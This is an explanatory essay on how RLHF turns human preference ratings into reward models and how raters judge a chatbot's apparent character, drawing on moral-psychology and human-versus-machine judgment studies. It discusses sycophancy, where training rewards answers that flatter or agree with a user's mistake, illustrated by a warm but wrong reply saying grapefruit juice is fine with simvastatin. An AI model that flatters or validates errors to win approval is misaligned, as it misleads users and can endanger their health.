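# How human raters infer character from AI responses, and what reward models learn from it

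## How ratings of AI answers become a training signal

Companies that build AI chatbots shape them partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A large language model begins as a program that continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Further training makes it answer questions, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In 2017, researchers applied RLHF to Atari games by having people compare clips of play. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

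Developers rely on people's preferences because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can still say which is better, and choosing between them is much easier than writing a good poem.

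When people compare answers, they are often comparing manner. In another of Lambert's examples, someone is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply brusquely tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other sympathises first, then recommends a practice run and some rest. The advice is nearly the same, but the second reply seems to come from a kinder author.

A response can also be appealing in manner but poor in substance, or the reverse. Suppose a person who takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, asks whether grapefruit juice with breakfast is all right. Response A reads: "It's lovely that you're taking such good care of your heart! You can relax about this one. Grapefruit juice goes perfectly well with your tablets." Response B reads: "No. Grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin in the blood, which can damage muscle." The kind words and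 assured tone of response A are displays, meaning features of a response that suggest a virtue in its author. A modest caveat or an expert turn of phrase would also be a display. The outcome is whether the response is correct and whether acting on it helps. Response A has more attractive displays but a much worse outcome. Which response does a rater (anyone who scores or compares AI responses) choose, and what does training do with many such choices?

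### From choices to scores

OpenAI described the standard method in 2022 for a model called InstructGPT. According to Lambert, developers first train the raw model on roughly 10,000 examples of requests with good answers. Next, the model produces several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts (the text a user sends), and raters rank them. Developers use these rankings, called preference data, to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model on about 31,000 prompts to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

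Raters often mark a point on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which ruled out ties. Common practice then reduces each comparison to one chosen and one rejected response, so a faint preference counts as much as a strong one. Meta added a term for preference strength when it trained its Llama 2 model, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. The calculation also leaves out the rater's reasons. "Chosen" means only that the response was rated better than the alternative. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair can be wrong and the pair can still be useful for training.

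The reward model is usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and response instead of the next word. (Some of the original model's leanings survive the change, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show.) To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. With r(A) for the score of response A, it is:

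P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater will choose either one. A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice, so the penalty is larger when the rejected response has the higher score.

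This method assumes that each response has a single number for its quality and that each choice is a noisy reading of the difference between two such numbers. These strong assumptions require preferences to be consistent: if raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. But Lambert notes that real preferences may be circular, that they can shift as a rater works through many examples, and that a single score compresses something with many dimensions.

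The assumption that matters most for displays of character is that raters' choices reveal quality. Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick the kind but wrong answer about grapefruit juice over the correct one. The best-fitting score for the kind answer is then about 1 point higher, whether the raters liked the kindness, trusted the assurance or knew no pharmacology.

### From scores to a trained model

Engineers call the language model they train with these scores the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

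Left unchecked, this goes wrong, because the reward model only approximates what people want. The policy can drift into repeated text, sudden changes of language, or mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in an absurd answer. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as the probabilities part. Training then aims to maximise:

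expected reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

This problem has an exact solution, from which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, begin their analysis. For each prompt, the policy's probability of giving a response y is proportional to the starting model's probability times an exponential of the reward:

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) × exp(β · r(y))

Here β is the optimisation strength, which sets how far training pushes the policy toward high reward and away from its starting behaviour. At β = 0 nothing changes. As β grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. The odds between any two responses shift according to the gap between their scores, so a feature that reliably earns a little extra reward becomes more common. In this idealised picture, training only reweights what the model could already produce, so a response that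 the starting model would never give stays at zero probability, however high its score.

Practical algorithms only approximate the formula. The meaning of β also varies between sources. Christian and colleagues use it as Shapira and colleagues do, but in Lambert's textbook β multiplies the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

Raters' choices also drive the results of two shortcuts. A developer can leave the policy unchanged, generate N responses to each prompt and show the user only the one with the highest score. Increasing N then has much the same effect as increasing β. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the chosen and rejected responses.

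### Who does the rating

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular chatbots. A developer signs a contract with a data company, agrees on detailed written instructions and receives the ratings in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. Developers also select the raters. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report from earlier publications that OpenAI chose annotators who often agreed with one another, and their agreement rate was 76%. Anthropic chose strong writers, expecting them to be good judges too, and their agreement rate was 63%. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. Much of any single rating is therefore noise or honest difference of taste, and a reward model can learn only patterns that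 recur across many ratings.

Ordinary users also rate responses. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses for the user to choose between, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote on which answer is better. Some companies train models on this feedback, while others use it only to compare models.

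Users rate answers to their own questions, unlike hired judges who rate answers to other people's. Some paid annotators also rate answers to their own questions, since they hold the conversation before they compare the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement contributes to sycophancy, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the response that shares it. Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the case calls for correction. In the grapefruit example, response A would be sycophantic if the person had added that fruit juice surely can't do any harm. Without such a cue it would just be wrong, and Shapira and colleagues likewise exclude errors that a model makes when the user has signalled no view.

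The rater is now often an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses under instructions much like those given to people. Under one influential early set of instructions, the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard length and the order of the two responses. Much of the appeal is the low cost. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Academic studies find that the cheaper data performs comparably, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

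Lambert's textbook gives a rule of thumb that human data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI data has little noise and a lot of bias. This seems to understate the bias in human data, since the same textbook lists sycophancy among the biases that can pass from preference data into models and describes it as reflecting "issues within humans". Collecting more ratings averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that most raters share.

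### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

Some tasks don't need a rater because a program can check the answer. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a program can compare the final answer with 77. If it asks for code that computes Fibonacci numbers, a program can run the code against a few tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On such tasks the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is charming. Lambert contrasts these tasks with a request to explain opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by choosing something else. Scoring that explanation requires judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness without an answer key.

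Training on checkable tasks has grown quickly since 2024, and reinforcement learning now uses an increasing share of the computing power behind leading models. But checkable tasks have not replaced preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the recipe for R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and other developers followed it closely. The recipe's final stage combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert writes that RLHF and related methods handle style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Even in mathematics, checking the final answer does not score the tone of the explanation.

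Developers have also tried to make open-ended tasks easier to check with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt that an LLM judge applies one by one. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt asking for a museum curator's suggestions of five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and also rewards engaging language that stimulates curiosity. The same reward can thus count both an outcome, such as the number of artefacts, and a display, such as engaging language.

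The source of the reward also affects where to look when something goes wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a verifiable reward favours agreeing with a user's mistake, the check is badly specified. A reward model that favours such agreement may be accurately reproducing its raters' preferences.

A rater may choose response A over response B because it is kinder, because it sounds more confident, or because the rater already believed that juice is harmless. A reward model must also score responses that were not in its training data, so it has to rely on features that winning responses tend to share. If kind answers are usually also correct, the data cannot show which quality raters were choosing. Pairs like the grapefruit one, where the kind answer is wrong and the flat one is right, can separate the two. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy, that only comparisons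 between a response that endorses the user's mistake and one that corrects it can raise the reward of one kind relative to the other. How often each kind wins depends partly on what raters infer about the response's author.

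## How people infer character from what others do

In January 2009 an American news programme named John Thain, the former head of the bank Merrill Lynch, the worst person in the world. He had spent $28,000 of company money on curtains for his office while cutting thousands of jobs. His pay of $83.1 million a year attracted much less anger. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) use the case in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* to introduce a theory of moral judgment. In their view, the curtains did little damage but seemed to show what kind of man Thain was. Psychologists developed the theory by studying how people judge other people, but a rater who reads a chatbot's answer may judge the chatbot in a similar way.

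### Judging the act or the person

Consequentialist theories of ethics hold that an act is right or wrong because of its results. Deontological theories hold that it depends on whether the act follows certain rules or duties. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, argue that psychologists took over these two theories and so mostly studied how people decide whether an act is wrong. Their own account draws on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that puts the character of the person at the centre. They offer it as a description of how people do judge, and leave open how people ought to. In person-centered judgment, someone evaluates an act mainly for what it shows about the character of whoever did it. The account makes five claims:

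- People want to know whether someone is good or bad, as well as whether an act was right or wrong.
- Some acts seem to reveal more about character than others, and people give these more weight.
- Judgments of an act and of the person behind it can come apart. In an act–person dissociation, people take the less wrong act as the sign of worse character.
- A judgment of character affects other judgments, such as whether the person intended a result or deserves blame for it.
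- Many apparent errors in moral judgment make sense for someone who is trying to work out what a person is like.

Psychologists often describe impressions of other people along two main dimensions: communion, which is care for relationships, and agency, which is ability and drive. Many papers call these warmth and competence. Moral character overlaps more with communion than with agency, but it isn't the same as friendliness. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite evidence that honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness shape overall impressions more than sociability does. Bauman and Helzer call morality the primary dimension on which people evaluate others.

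People asked to describe a moral person mostly mention integrity and empathy. Integrity means being trustworthy and treating others fairly, and a person who lacks it may cheat a partner when they would gain from it. Empathy suggests that a person wants to help others and would refrain from harming them. Uhlmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which young children preferred to seek moral advice from an adult with poor intellect and healthy emotions rather than from one with good intellect and unhealthy emotions.

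Kind words in a chatbot's answer suggest empathy, a modest caveat suggests integrity, and an expert tone suggests agency. Readers can see from the answer alone whether it is friendly, but they can't tell whether it is honest without checking it against something else.

### Why some acts reveal more than others

The informational value of an act is how much it seems to reveal about the actor's character. Suppose, for example, that one executive in ten is selfish, and that 30% of selfish executives but only 1% of the others would ask their company for a marble table. Hearing that an executive made this request should then raise the probability that they are selfish from 10% to about 77%. If 90% of selfish executives and 80% of the others ask for a high salary, a salary request should raise it only to about 11%. The calculation depends on how much more often selfish people do the act than other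 people do, not on how much harm the act causes.

People probably don't do this calculation, but they do draw stronger conclusions from some acts than from others. According to Uhlmann and colleagues, acts seem more revealing when they are rare or extreme, or when they have few plausible motives. People also read more into an act that requires a sacrifice from the actor, that comes with genuine emotion, or that the actor decides on quickly.

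Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, tested how the speed of a decision affects judgements of character. They told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who had each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate deliberated for a long time. Participants thought better of Justin's character than of Nate's when both men handed in the wallets, and worse of it when both kept the money. In a second experiment, 553 students read about a poor mother whose wealthy employer offered to triple her salary if he could adopt her son, though she had reason to suspect his intentions. Participants judged her more harshly if she accepted in three seconds than if she took three days. They took speed as a sign that she was certain, and certainty as a sign that she had no competing motive.

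Participants also thought somewhat better of the mother if she refused in three seconds, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .09). A weaker effect for the good act fits an older finding that bad acts count for more than good ones in judgments of character. Good acts have more possible explanations. A selfish person may give to charity to make a good impression, but a good person has little reason to steal. In the arithmetic above, a kind act is therefore weak evidence of good character, because selfish people do kind things too.

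With ability, by contrast, a success seems to reveal more than a failure, because a strong chess player sometimes blunders but a weak one can't play a brilliant game by accident.

### Experiments on perks, cruelty and rudeness

Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 81 adults to compare two candidates for chief executive with similar backgrounds. One candidate wanted $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million a year plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. Each participant read that the bonus was cash, a marble table, or a marble table engraved with the candidate's portrait. The first two columns use scales from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour the cheaper candidate. The last column gives ratings from 1 to 7 of how much each request revealed about the person who made it.

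| Bonus | Whom to hire | Who has more integrity | How revealing: bonus / $2 million salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 in cash | +0.83 | +1.08 | 4.28 / 4.10 |
| Marble table | −0.54 | +0.01 | 4.45 / 3.74 |
| Engraved marble table | −1.04 | −1.16 | 5.57 / 4.31 |

Anyone who looked only at cost would always hire the cheaper candidate. Uhlmann and colleagues later wrote that participants preferred paying another candidate $1 million more to hiring the one who asked for the table. The published averages and standard deviations firmly support this only for the engraved table. For the plain table, the 95% interval around the hiring preference runs from about −1.2 to +0.1, which includes indifference. The difference in preference between cash and either table is much clearer. How revealing the request seemed accounted statistically for about a fifth of the effect, so participants must also have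 had other reasons.

The same researchers found an act–person dissociation in judgments of two violent men. Each man learns that his girlfriend has been unfaithful. One beats up his girlfriend, and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. Sixty-eight students compared the men on seven-point scales, where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers meant a harsher view of the man who beat the cat. They rated his act as less wrong (3.04) but his character as worse (4.47), and 76% of the students individually showed this pattern. The dissociation also appeared without a side-by-side comparison, in a second study where 273 adults each read about only one of the men and judged either the act or the person on a 100-point scale. Beating the cat scored 73 for wrongness and beating the girlfriend 80, but the man who beat the cat scored 61 for bad character and the other man 51.

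A third experiment, described in Schweinsberg (2015), *Online Supplements for the Pipeline Project*, compared two rude chief executives. John never greets any of his employees. Robert chats with his white employees but ignores Black employees who say hello. About 80% of the staff at both companies are white, so John snubs roughly five times as large a share of his staff as Robert does. The 46 participants still judged Robert the worse person. Their rating was 2.66 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no difference and lower numbers counted against Robert. They also found his behaviour more revealing (3.04).

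This is weaker evidence for the theory than the cat experiment. The researchers didn't ask whose behaviour was worse, and a person who judges by rules would also condemn racial discrimination. In *When Actions Speak Volumes*, Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier asked 82 Americans to compare two managers, judging their acts and their characters separately. One manager punches a coworker he dislikes, and the other mutters a racial slur about the coworker without anyone hearing. Participants thought the punch was the worse act, but they thought the man who used the slur had the worse character.

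People can also think badly of someone who does good. In another experiment in Schweinsberg's supplements, 79 people compared two assistants. One gives mice tumours in a cancer laboratory and then injects them with experimental drugs. The other shampoos gerbils in an expensive pet shop and ties bows on them. Participants found the laboratory work far more praiseworthy, but thought the woman who did it was less caring and more cold-hearted. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hospital administrator buys equipment that will save many lives instead of paying for one boy's operation. Participants approved of the decision but thought less of the administrator's character. They still rated this administrator a better leader than one who chose the boy, so how much warmth matters may depend on the role someone has to fill.

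### Which findings have held up

In *The pipeline project*, Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues (2016) report an unusually large check on this research. Uhlmann and his collaborators volunteered ten unpublished studies, which 25 research groups in six countries repeated. Six of the ten tested the person-centered account, and the replications supported all six, two with qualifications.

The comparison of the two rude executives replicated with 3,040 people, who judged Robert slightly more harshly than the original participants had (2.38). The comparison of the laboratory and pet-shop assistants gave nearly the same results as the original with 3,016 people. A study of tipping, in which a diner leaves either $14 in notes or the full expected tip of $15 as a bag of pennies, replicated less well. Americans consistently thought worse of the diner when he used pennies, but results elsewhere varied,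 and Dutch participants thought better of him. Even in the original study, people thought leaving pennies was the more blameworthy act, so there was no act–person dissociation.

The project didn't repeat the experiments with the cat or the marble table, but one of its ten studies also concerned perks. In the original version, a small perk hurt the reputation of a charity's head but not that of a company's head. The new version had 2,888 participants (Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2016, *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects*), and the perk hurt both reputations equally. The team counted this as a failed replication because the difference between charities and companies had disappeared. The result still supports the marble table finding that people think less of a company executive who takes a perk.

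Uhlmann and his collaborators chose the groups that repeated their work, which may have favoured positive results. But the groups used large samples, and the project published its analysis plan in advance. The larger limitation is that participants answered questions about short invented stories, with nothing at stake.

### How people put the evidence together

Robert's politeness to most of his staff makes him look worse, because it shows that he can be polite and chooses whom to ignore. People therefore don't simply add up good and bad acts. Similarly, participants thought better of a company that gave nothing to charity than of one that gave and then spent even more on advertising the gift. The replication project also found this result, although the effect was smaller than in the original study.

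What people say about themselves changes how others judge their conduct. In the replication project, participants read about a man who had gone hunting and rated how much they trusted him on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was −0.67 if he ran a hunters' association and −2.87 if he was an animal rights activist. The gap remained among participants who thought hunting was acceptable, so they seem to have objected to his inconsistency. By the same logic, a chatbot that presents itself as careful might lose more trust over a careless mistake than one that makes no such claim.

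Judgments of character can also change how people see the act itself. Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier asked 249 Americans to compare stealing a car with privately defacing a picture of Martin Luther King Jr. Among participants who judged the acts first, 37% thought defacing the picture was worse, compared with 51% of those who first judged which act showed worse character. Both groups had the same information and differed only in the order of the questions.

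A person's intentions can even affect what others remember about an event and what they think caused it. Uhlmann and colleagues describe an experiment about a customer who left a restaurant without paying. Participants remembered the bill as larger if he had done it on purpose than if he had forgotten. In another experiment, people were more likely to see a speeding driver as the cause of an accident if he was rushing home to hide cocaine rather than a present.

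### When character is a good guide, and when it isn't

Uhlmann and colleagues argue that these habits are mostly reasonable. People need to know whom they can rely on, and the character behind an act may last long after the act is over. A board that hires a chief executive has to predict thousands of decisions it will never see. A candidate's foolish request may help predict those decisions, even if the request costs little. Research also supports the participants who condemned the man who beat the cat, because cruelty to animals predicts other antisocial behaviour.

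The defence fits some of the experiments better than others. Participants who thought Robert was the worse person did not expect him to behave any worse than John in future. This result comes from one question put to 46 people, but it suggests that people can condemn someone's character without expecting worse behaviour from them. Uhlmann and colleagues also limit their defence to cases where there is no evidence that the information about character is irrelevant.

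A language model often fails to meet that condition. It gives up nothing by writing a kind sentence, and such sentences are common because training makes rewarded phrases more frequent. If a model opens 90% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong answers with a kind phrase, readers can't use the phrase to tell whether an answer is correct. The other cues are no more informative. The speed of a reply depends on the hardware and the length of the text, and readers can't check whether there is any emotion behind the words.

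In *Moral character evaluation*, Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum compare judging a person to testing a car. Brake lights that flash are a good sign only if someone has just pressed the brake. They argue that people likewise give credit for a good act when they believe the right thoughts led to it. Someone who reads "I'm not entirely sure" in a chatbot's answer sees the phrase but not what produced it. The phrase is useful if the model produces it mainly when its answer is likely to be wrong, but not if it appears in every answer.

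The usual way of collecting ratings weakens the inference further, because both responses in a pair often come from the same model. The rater may feel that the kinder response has a kinder author even when one model wrote both.

A model's character still matters, since a person who uses the same chatbot every day has good reason to care whether it tends to flatter people or admit mistakes. But these tendencies show up over many answers, especially those where flattery and accuracy conflict, and a rater usually sees only a few lines.

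### Three predictions about raters

The participants in these experiments judged people, not AI responses, so the predictions below are inferences. They hold only if people judge a chatbot's text at least partly as they judge a person's conduct.

Prediction 1 is that displays raise ratings when two responses are equally accurate. A rater who wants to know what the author is like will find a display relevant even if it adds nothing to the content. The effect of kindness should be small, because kind words are common and have many possible motives. It could still matter for training, since a weak preference usually counts as much as a strong one. If nearly every answer is kind, a rare curt answer reveals more about its author, so raters may penalise that author more than they reward kind ones. A fair test would compare responses that contain the same facts and differ only in the display, and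 an even split among raters would show that the prediction is wrong.

Prediction 2 is that displays of good character hide errors. A rater who has formed a good impression of the author should notice fewer mistakes and think the remaining ones less serious. Support comes from the experiments in which people's view of someone's character changed how they saw the act or remembered the bill. Psychologists have also found that people think someone less competent after learning that the person acted immorally. But these experiments mostly show that a bad impression makes things look worse, and a good impression may not improve them as much. The effect should also shrink when the rater can easily check the facts. To test the prediction, researchers could put the same error into a warm answer and a flat one, then count how many people find it in each.

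Prediction 3 is that raters will penalize a harmless slip that suggests bad character more than a factual error that does greater harm. Suppose one chatbot correctly warns a patient about grapefruit juice, then adds that the patient could have read the leaflet. Another is friendly throughout but gives the wrong advice. The remark about the leaflet hurts nobody, but it has few innocent explanations. The wrong advice could come from a gap in knowledge, which reveals little about whether the chatbot cares. If raters respond as people did to the man who beat the cat, they will often prefer the second chatbot, even when they know its answer is wrong.

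Of the three, this prediction goes furthest beyond the evidence. Participants who thought worse of the man who beat the cat still thought beating the girlfriend was the worse act. Uhlmann and Zhu argue that people focus more on harm when they judge an act, and more on desirable traits when they judge a person. The wording of a rating task could therefore determine the result. A rater asked which answer is more accurate is judging something close to an act and should penalise the wrong advice, while a rater asked which assistant they would rather talk to is judging something closer to a person. Raters are often asked which response is better, and they can answer that by judging either the act or the person.

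## Whether people judge an AI as a person or as a machine

All three predictions assume that people judge chatbots partly as they judge one another. A large set of experiments suggests that people hold machines to a different standard. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave 5,904 Americans short stories about an action and its result. In one story, an excavator digs through an unmarked grave. In another, the official responsible for a coastal town tries a risky plan to save everyone from a tsunami, and it fails. Some participants read that a person had acted and others read that a machine had, but the stories were otherwise identical.

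Participants forgave the machine less than the person for accidents, especially when someone got hurt. But in stories about biased hiring or university admissions, they condemned the person more, so a general dislike of machines can't explain both results.

### Intentions for people, outcomes for machines

Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each act was. Hidalgo and colleagues put more than 27,000 responses on scales from 0 to 1 and fitted the same equation twice, once for people's acts and once for machines' acts. Apart from an adjustment for how harsh each participant was in general, it reads:

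wrongness = b₁ × harm + b₂ × intention + b₃ × (harm × intention)

With the last term, harm can count for more when the act seems deliberate. In a pure accident, where intention is 0, going from no harm to extreme harm adds 0.37 to the wrongness of a machine's act but only 0.21 to a person's. For a fully deliberate act, the same change adds 0.72 for a machine and 0.75 for a person, so the difference almost disappears. Intention matters more for people. When the harm is extreme, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.40 to the wrongness of a person's act and 0.20 to a machine's.

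Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They call this a simplification, and the figures support that, since intention still makes a machine's act look worse. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo adds that if people simply preferred humans, the gap between how they judge humans and machines would be the same at every level of harm and intention, but the gap varies.

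Participants also saw people's actions as either very intentional or barely intentional, and machines' actions as somewhere in between. When a car swerved to avoid a falling tree and hit a pedestrian, they attributed more intention to a self-driving car than to a human driver. People seem able to fully excuse a human for an accident, but not a machine.

If raters judge chatbots by outcomes, Prediction 3 is probably wrong. They should prefer the rude chatbot that gives correct advice about grapefruit juice to the friendly one that gives wrong advice.

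However, the participants knew the outcome because it was in the story, whereas a rater reads the answer before anybody drinks the juice. To judge the answer by its outcome, the rater has to predict the harm, and a rater who knows no pharmacology won't foresee any. Raters may therefore intend to judge by outcomes but still rely on what they can see, including the displays.

The equation also describes how wrong an act seemed rather than what the act showed about character. The machines in the stories mostly drove, dug or screened applicants, and none of them talked to the participant. Another problem is statistical, because the equation treats harm and intention as fixed inputs, although participants rated both differently depending on who had acted. Hidalgo and colleagues call this assumption "heroic" and present the equation as a rough description.

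In an older experiment by Malle and colleagues, people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train so that it killed one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for failing to divert it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

### Whether people see character in a machine

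People ascribe character to machines when researchers ask them to. In an experiment reported in *Artificial virtue* (Gamez, Shank and colleagues, 2020), participants read about a person or an AI that behaved well or badly in a matter of truth, justice, fear, wealth or honour, then judged how virtuous or vicious that person or AI was. They saw both virtue and vice in the AI, though less than in a person who did the same thing, and their explanations for the AI were more varied and complicated. Even a weaker impression could affect ratings, since a slight preference usually counts as much as a strong one.

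How similarly people judge machines and humans may depend on what sort of mind they think the machine has. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) tested this in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, a follow-up to the earlier work, which by their count included more than 80 experiments. They distinguished agency, here the ability to plan and act, from experience, the ability to feel. Their 625 British participants read nine stories about Alice. For some participants, Alice was a human. For the rest, she was a machine described as having high or low agency and high or low experience.

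When the machine was described as high-agency, participants gave less weight to harm in accidents and more weight to intention, as they did for the human Alice. For a severe accident (harm 0.8, intention 0.1), the fitted equations predict a wrongness of 0.52 for a low-agency machine, 0.42 for a high-agency machine and 0.38 for a human. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the average distance from the human standard was 0.068 for the low-agency machine and 0.030 for the high-agency machine. Describing the machine as able to feel had no reliable effect.

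A few words of description therefore moved people's judgments more than halfway from the machine standard to the human one. A chatbot that explains its reasons and plans its next step shows more agency than any of the machines in these stories, so people may judge it more like a person. This is a guess, because the participants encountered the machine only in a story.

Readers form impressions of character from text that language models write. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A student wrote one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers used the best of 68 students' answers but took GPT-4's first attempt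 each time.

Participants didn't know that a computer had produced any of the passages, and only seven guessed. For each pair, they said which author seemed more virtuous, more trustworthy and so on, or expressed no preference. The table shows how many more pairs, out of ten, the average participant awarded to GPT-4 than to the student.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, in pairs out of ten |
|---|---|
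| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| A better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.1 |

GPT-4's lead was largest on qualities related to ability. Its lead on virtue and trustworthiness was smaller but clear, while its lead on compassion could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer, which may have helped it. Participants judged which author was the better person from a few hundred characters of text, before they learned that a computer had produced one passage in each pair. The results therefore don't show that they would judge a known AI the same way. After they were told about the computer, 80% of participants identified its passage more than half the time, but they did not rate the authors' character again.

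Raters of chatbots know that they are reading an AI's output, as did the 270 American Reddit users whom Mao, Shi and colleagues studied in July 2026 (*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, 2026). The participants read a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines beside a panel labelled "AI Assistant". The panel only summarised the post for some participants, but also tagged the topic and checked facts for others. About half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

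Participants who saw three functions agreed that the assistant could do more. But after correction for multiple comparisons, neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably changed how intelligent, honest, able or well-meaning the assistant seemed. A visible sign of competence did not improve the general impression of its character, at least after one brief encounter with a panel that couldn't reply.

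Participants gave the assistant a low average rating for person-likeness, 2.6 out of 7, but rated it 4.8 for integrity and 4.1 for benevolence, meaning concern for their interests. Those who found it more person-like also thought it more benevolent, even when Mao and colleagues accounted for perceived intelligence, but they did not think it more honest or more able. These answers all came from the same survey, so participants may have called the assistant person-like because they already thought it kind. If seeming person-like does make a chatbot seem more benevolent, a personal manner would make it seem more caring but not more accurate.

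People therefore seem to apply a mixed standard to AI. They care more about results than they would with a person, but they readily describe an AI as honest or well-meaning, and they judge it more like a person when it seems able to plan. Their reaction to a mistake is a harder test, because they can hold it against one answer or against the whole system.

### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. The name comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical formula also predicted each student's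 percentile. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the formula's on the next ten students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

Before choosing, some participants practised on 15 students and saw their own errors, some saw the formula's errors, some saw both, and some saw neither. Among those who saw both, the formula's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants' own by 27, so anyone who wanted to earn more should have chosen the formula.

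Participants who had seen the formula's errors were much less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in it was 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no predictions. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. The pattern recurred when people had to rank American states by number of airline passengers, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the formula's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw how both the formula and a human performed, and 610 of them saw the formula do better. As a group, the 741 were still among the least likely to choose it.

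Pride in one's own judgment could explain some of this, but participants who had seen the formula err were still reluctant to use it in the last study, where the alternative was a stranger's judgment. The evidence is slightly less consistent for people who saw the formula perform better. In one of the two airline studies, they were more reluctant to use it than people who had not seen its predictions, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = .11). A repeat with more than a thousand participants found a clear difference.

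Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They showed 202 people a photograph of someone and asked them to guess the person's weight. Each participant then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise the guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged those people's guesses. The researchers measured what share of the distance to the advice each participant moved:

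weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.45 and other people's advice 0.30. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 after advice from the algorithm and to 149 after advice from other people. Participants also relied more on algorithms when they predicted the popularity of songs or whether one person would find another attractive. Other researchers, asked by Logg and colleagues to forecast the attraction result, expected participants to rely more on people.

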